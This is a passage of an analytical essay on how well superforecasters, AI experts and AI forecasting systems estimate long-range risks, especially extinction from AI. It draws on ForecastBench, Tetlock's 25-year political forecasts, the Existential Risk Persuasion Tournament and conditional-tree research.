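Hatch thinks human judgment is worth most when nothing like the event has happened before, which is when critics think superforecasters are weakest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes his remark to the New York Times in early 2026 that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing.

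His main example is Covid. He told Thoman that most experts relied on models built from past data and expected the outbreak to stay contained. Superforecasters, who weren't tied to any one model, did much better at judging how quickly it would spread, and they expected a vaccine far sooner than the experts did.

Covid is an impressive example, but the company chose it, and an AI catastrophe would differ in important ways. There had been flu pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and SARS in 2003, so forecasters had a choice of base rates. Governments published new case counts every day, and a forecaster who was wrong about March could correct the mistake in April. Superforecasters also did this work after the virus had appeared. Hatch says that some people had considered a pandemic beforehand but didn't give it a high probability. Covid is therefore decent evidence that superforecasters would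 react quickly to an AI disaster that unfolded over months and produced data along the way, but much weaker evidence that they could estimate in 2023 the probability of one that might happen in 2070.

The complaint about looking backward also applies to Hatch's own method, which starts with a base rate. Superforecasters may be quicker to stop relying on the past when it is no longer a good guide, but AI is a hard test of that. Alexander says both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

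Hatch comes closest to addressing AI risk in the same conversation with Thoman, where he talks about "dark gray swans", unlikely but damaging events that people can foresee as possibilities. He thinks some AI risks belong in this group, along with another pandemic and a global conflict. He says drawing attention to these events helps people prepare. Few of the critics would object to this modest claim, but identifying a danger doesn't show that forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

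Malcolm Murray, a superforecaster who works on AI risk management, distinguishes prediction from forecasting in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*. Researchers in the 1950s predicted that they would solve general intelligence in a summer, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would be able to do radiologists' work within five years. A forecaster would have looked for a base rate, then for factors that might make the event more or less likely. Murray sees no point in more predictions about AI but a great need for detailed forecasts. He runs studies in which experts write down their reasons, discuss them and revise their numbers, and he once brought in a superforecaster to challenge AI experts' thinking about cyber and biological risks.

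Murray's distinction between good and bad methods is fair. Hinton's claim would probably have been better if someone had asked how long earlier technologies took to replace a profession. But a person can follow a good method and still be badly wrong about 2070 if there is no suitable base rate to start from.

### A contest with the machines

Hatch's claim about sparse data is part of an argument with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) over ForecastBench, the benchmark on which AI systems probably caught up with superforecasters in July 2026. One system, from Cassi AI, even ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

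Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago." Their forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and made few updates, so the benchmark leaves out two things that helped make them accurate in the tournament. The newer AI systems have also answered none of the same questions, so FRI compares them using a statistical adjustment, which it admits grows less reliable over time. Many of the questions are about subjects such as interest rates, temperatures or how many goals Lionel Messi will score, where quick access to data is a big advantage.

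Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. But *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten the market price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Good Judgment has better evidence from the Financial Times, which compared superforecasters, markets and an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market. In September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But forecasters have decades of data on these decisions, so the comparison doesn't test whether people do better when data are sparse.

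de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, has become less sure that judgment matters so much. People often fall back on it, he argues, because they don't have time for a full analysis, while an AI agent can do a week of human research in half an hour and find base rates for nearly every part of a forecast.

Hatch wants to settle the matter with a competition in which superforecasters and AI systems would answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring. He has invited the leading AI companies, but none had accepted when he wrote in summer 2026. Metaculus already runs something similar with its own professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of them beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had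 been about 20 points. Hatch doesn't regard Metaculus's professionals as equivalent to his superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions before Good Judgment will consider them.

Good Judgment wants its contest to cover a range of time horizons and subjects that real decision makers have chosen. Such a contest would test Hatch's claim about sparse data much better than ForecastBench does. But even a clear win for the superforecasters would only show that they forecast better than machines on questions that had already closed, and both could still be poor at forecasting 2070.

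## What the evidence says about long horizons and AI

Some probability forecasts of political events 25 years ahead are now old enough to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined a set of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock had collected the forecasts as a sideline to his study of political experts, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters were specialists and well-educated generalists. None were superforecasters, since the tournament that produced the name was still more than a decade away.

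### Forecasts that have come due

In both years the forecasters went through a list of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and judged how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared them with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every case the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known at the time. These are Brier scores of the kind that square only one gap, so a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25 and lower is better:

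| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| True base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

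Over 25 years, nuclear specialists had half the error of someone who knew only the true base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that later declared that they had a nuclear bomb and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons.

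So accuracy can last beyond a few years, and how quickly it fades depends on the subject. But the study is small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

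AI catastrophe is harder to forecast because it has no comparable record. A specialist in 1988 could check which countries had weapons programmes and threatening neighbours, and see what earlier countries in that position had done.

Forecasts for different horizons also have to be consistent with each other. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year is therefore a 63.4% chance over a century. Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Tetlock's forecasters came closer to the formula than to simple adding, but they tended to raise their estimates too little for longer horizons. Someone who gave a border change a 10% chance over five years should have given it 41% over 25 if the risk was steady. The nuclear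 specialists came closest to the formula.

The formula is much less useful when the yearly risk changes, as it almost certainly does with AI. A system can't take over before it exists, and the danger might rise quickly once it does, or fall again if people learn to make such systems safe.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war, which resembles AI extinction more closely because its base rate since 1945 was zero. Specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and generalists gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but one period without war is weak evidence about which group estimated the risk more accurately. If a war had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists. Over a hundred years the two groups gave nearly the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so there was no real disagreement for their track records to settle.

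### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers counted it as extinction if AI reduced the world's population below 5,000. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered that question, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI:

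| Median chance of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters must have expected the risk to grow a lot. If the yearly risk stayed at the level they gave for the years to 2030, the total by 2100 would be about 0.001%, and their forecast was nearly 400 times that. Past rates are no help in working out when that growth will start.

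FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. People who were good at this gave lower risks. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group. Hadshar thinks this would justify giving more weight to the lower numbers if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy, which is plausible but unproven over long periods. The superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have talked to each other a lot. Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal that the consensus is wrong, because it rewards people for predicting the consensus.

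The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of the XPT's experts, across all its subjects, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These figures come from the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. Readers there also noted a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds (one in so many) rather than a percentage. One FRI employee expected superforecasters to be less sensitive to the wording, which seems right, but FRI hadn't tested them.

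### Underestimating AI

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them that September. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical superforecaster or expert did not beat a rule that continued the current trend.

Superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three others on benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. All four results came from the same run of progress in language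 models, so the errors are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

Superforecasters also expected slower progress than experts did on hydrogen, and there their caution made them more accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. On AI, the same caution made them less accurate than the experts, which fits the critics' suspicion that expecting slow change works until a technology speeds up.

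Four results on AI tests are not much evidence that superforecasters underestimated the risk from AI, because most of their disagreement with AI experts is about what happens after AGI arrives. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters who answered it raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, though the new question didn't say that AI had to be the cause. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was a sixth of the experts', so slow timelines account for only some of their low estimate.

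However, AGI "by 2070" in the survey could mean 2030 or 2069. An early arrival would leave less time to make AGI safe and more time before 2100 for things to go wrong. Someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected might reasonably give an estimate above 1%.

Superforecasters have since come to expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters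 moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 points.

In the 2026 survey, FRI also asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If so, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. FRI hadn't asked this in the first survey, so there are no earlier dates to compare with these, but superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than the experts did.

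They may still have been too slow. In the same survey, superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Other forecasters have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The respondents weren't selected for accuracy, and most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030, and three-quarters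 gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction.

Even this group did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in another study also badly underestimated how much AI could help people in biology. That mistake is more worrying than a wrong forecast of a mathematics score, because biology is one area where AI could do serious harm.

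### When good forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between XPT forecasters' accuracy on the 38 closed questions and their estimates of long-range risk. If skill over short periods led people to the right answer about 2100, the most accurate forecasters should at least have leaned one way. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected them later.

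Groups of proven forecasters also disagree with each other. Here are four answers to roughly the same question, all assuming AGI by 2070:

| Group | What they forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 38% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI, by 2200 | 6% |
| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction by 2200 | 3% |
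| XPT AI experts | Human extinction by 2200 | 7% |

Samotsvety's question covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including through deliberate misuse, while the XPT participants were asked only about extinction. This difference in wording probably explains only part of the gap between 6% and 38%.

Membership probably explains more of the gap between the groups. Samotsvety began with three successful forecasters who invited others with strong records, some of them through friends, and several of the eleven who answered were already committed effective altruists. The five who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group, but that is still nearly four times Good Judgment's figure. Most of the eleven had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and about five had some expertise in AI. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%,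 a wider spread than the gap between the two groups. Some Samotsvety members are also superforecasters.

AI experts' long-range forecasts may be unreliable too. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no one is likely to prove them wrong.

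That may well be true, but the extreme forecasts also have a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should expect little harm in the next few years and a great deal over the century. This doesn't explain as well why these forecasters misjudged everyone else's opinion. The same suspicion applies to people with very low estimates, since nobody will prove them wrong soon either.

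Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views, but this doesn't prove that they were stubborn. Several participants later described the discussion as slow and thin. They were arguing in comment threads with strangers who went by usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by the time it came.

### Looking for earlier signs

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call near-term proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive." FRI has looked for them with conditional trees, a more systematic version of Hatch's rough indicator. Researchers ask people which nearer event would most change their estimate of a distant one, such as extinction by 2100. They then ask for that estimate twice, once assuming the nearer event happens and once assuming it doesn't, and can add further events to each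 branch. The nearer event is informative if the two estimates are far apart and the event is neither very likely nor very unlikely. An event that would double someone's estimate isn't worth watching if it has a one in a million chance of happening.

In a related pilot survey with FRI, METR (2025) gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical AI test results and asked how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, if each result came true.

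In its 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked 22 participants to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow this gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of twenty.

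There is a mathematical reason to expect this, though it sounds like stubbornness again. Suppose both sides give some event a 20% chance, and the worried side would raise its risk forecast from 20% to 30% if the event happened. To be consistent, it must lower that forecast to 17.5% if the event didn't happen. The sceptics would go from 0.12% to 0.4% if it happened and to 0.05% if it didn't. The gap between the two sides would widen to 29.6 points if the event happened and shrink to about 17.5 if it didn't, but on average it would stay the same. An event can be expected to bring the two sides together only if they disagree about how likely it is. In the XPT, though, the people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed about 45 shorter-range indicators.

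So the method may be working properly, and the two sides may expect much the same from the next few years, with some exceptions. For example, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, that would be some evidence for the experts' view of the pace of AI, but it wouldn't settle what AGI will do to people.

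AI forecasters could make the search much faster by estimating thousands of branches in the time a person needs for a few. But as of November 2026, researchers still didn't know how good AI forecasters were at conditional questions.
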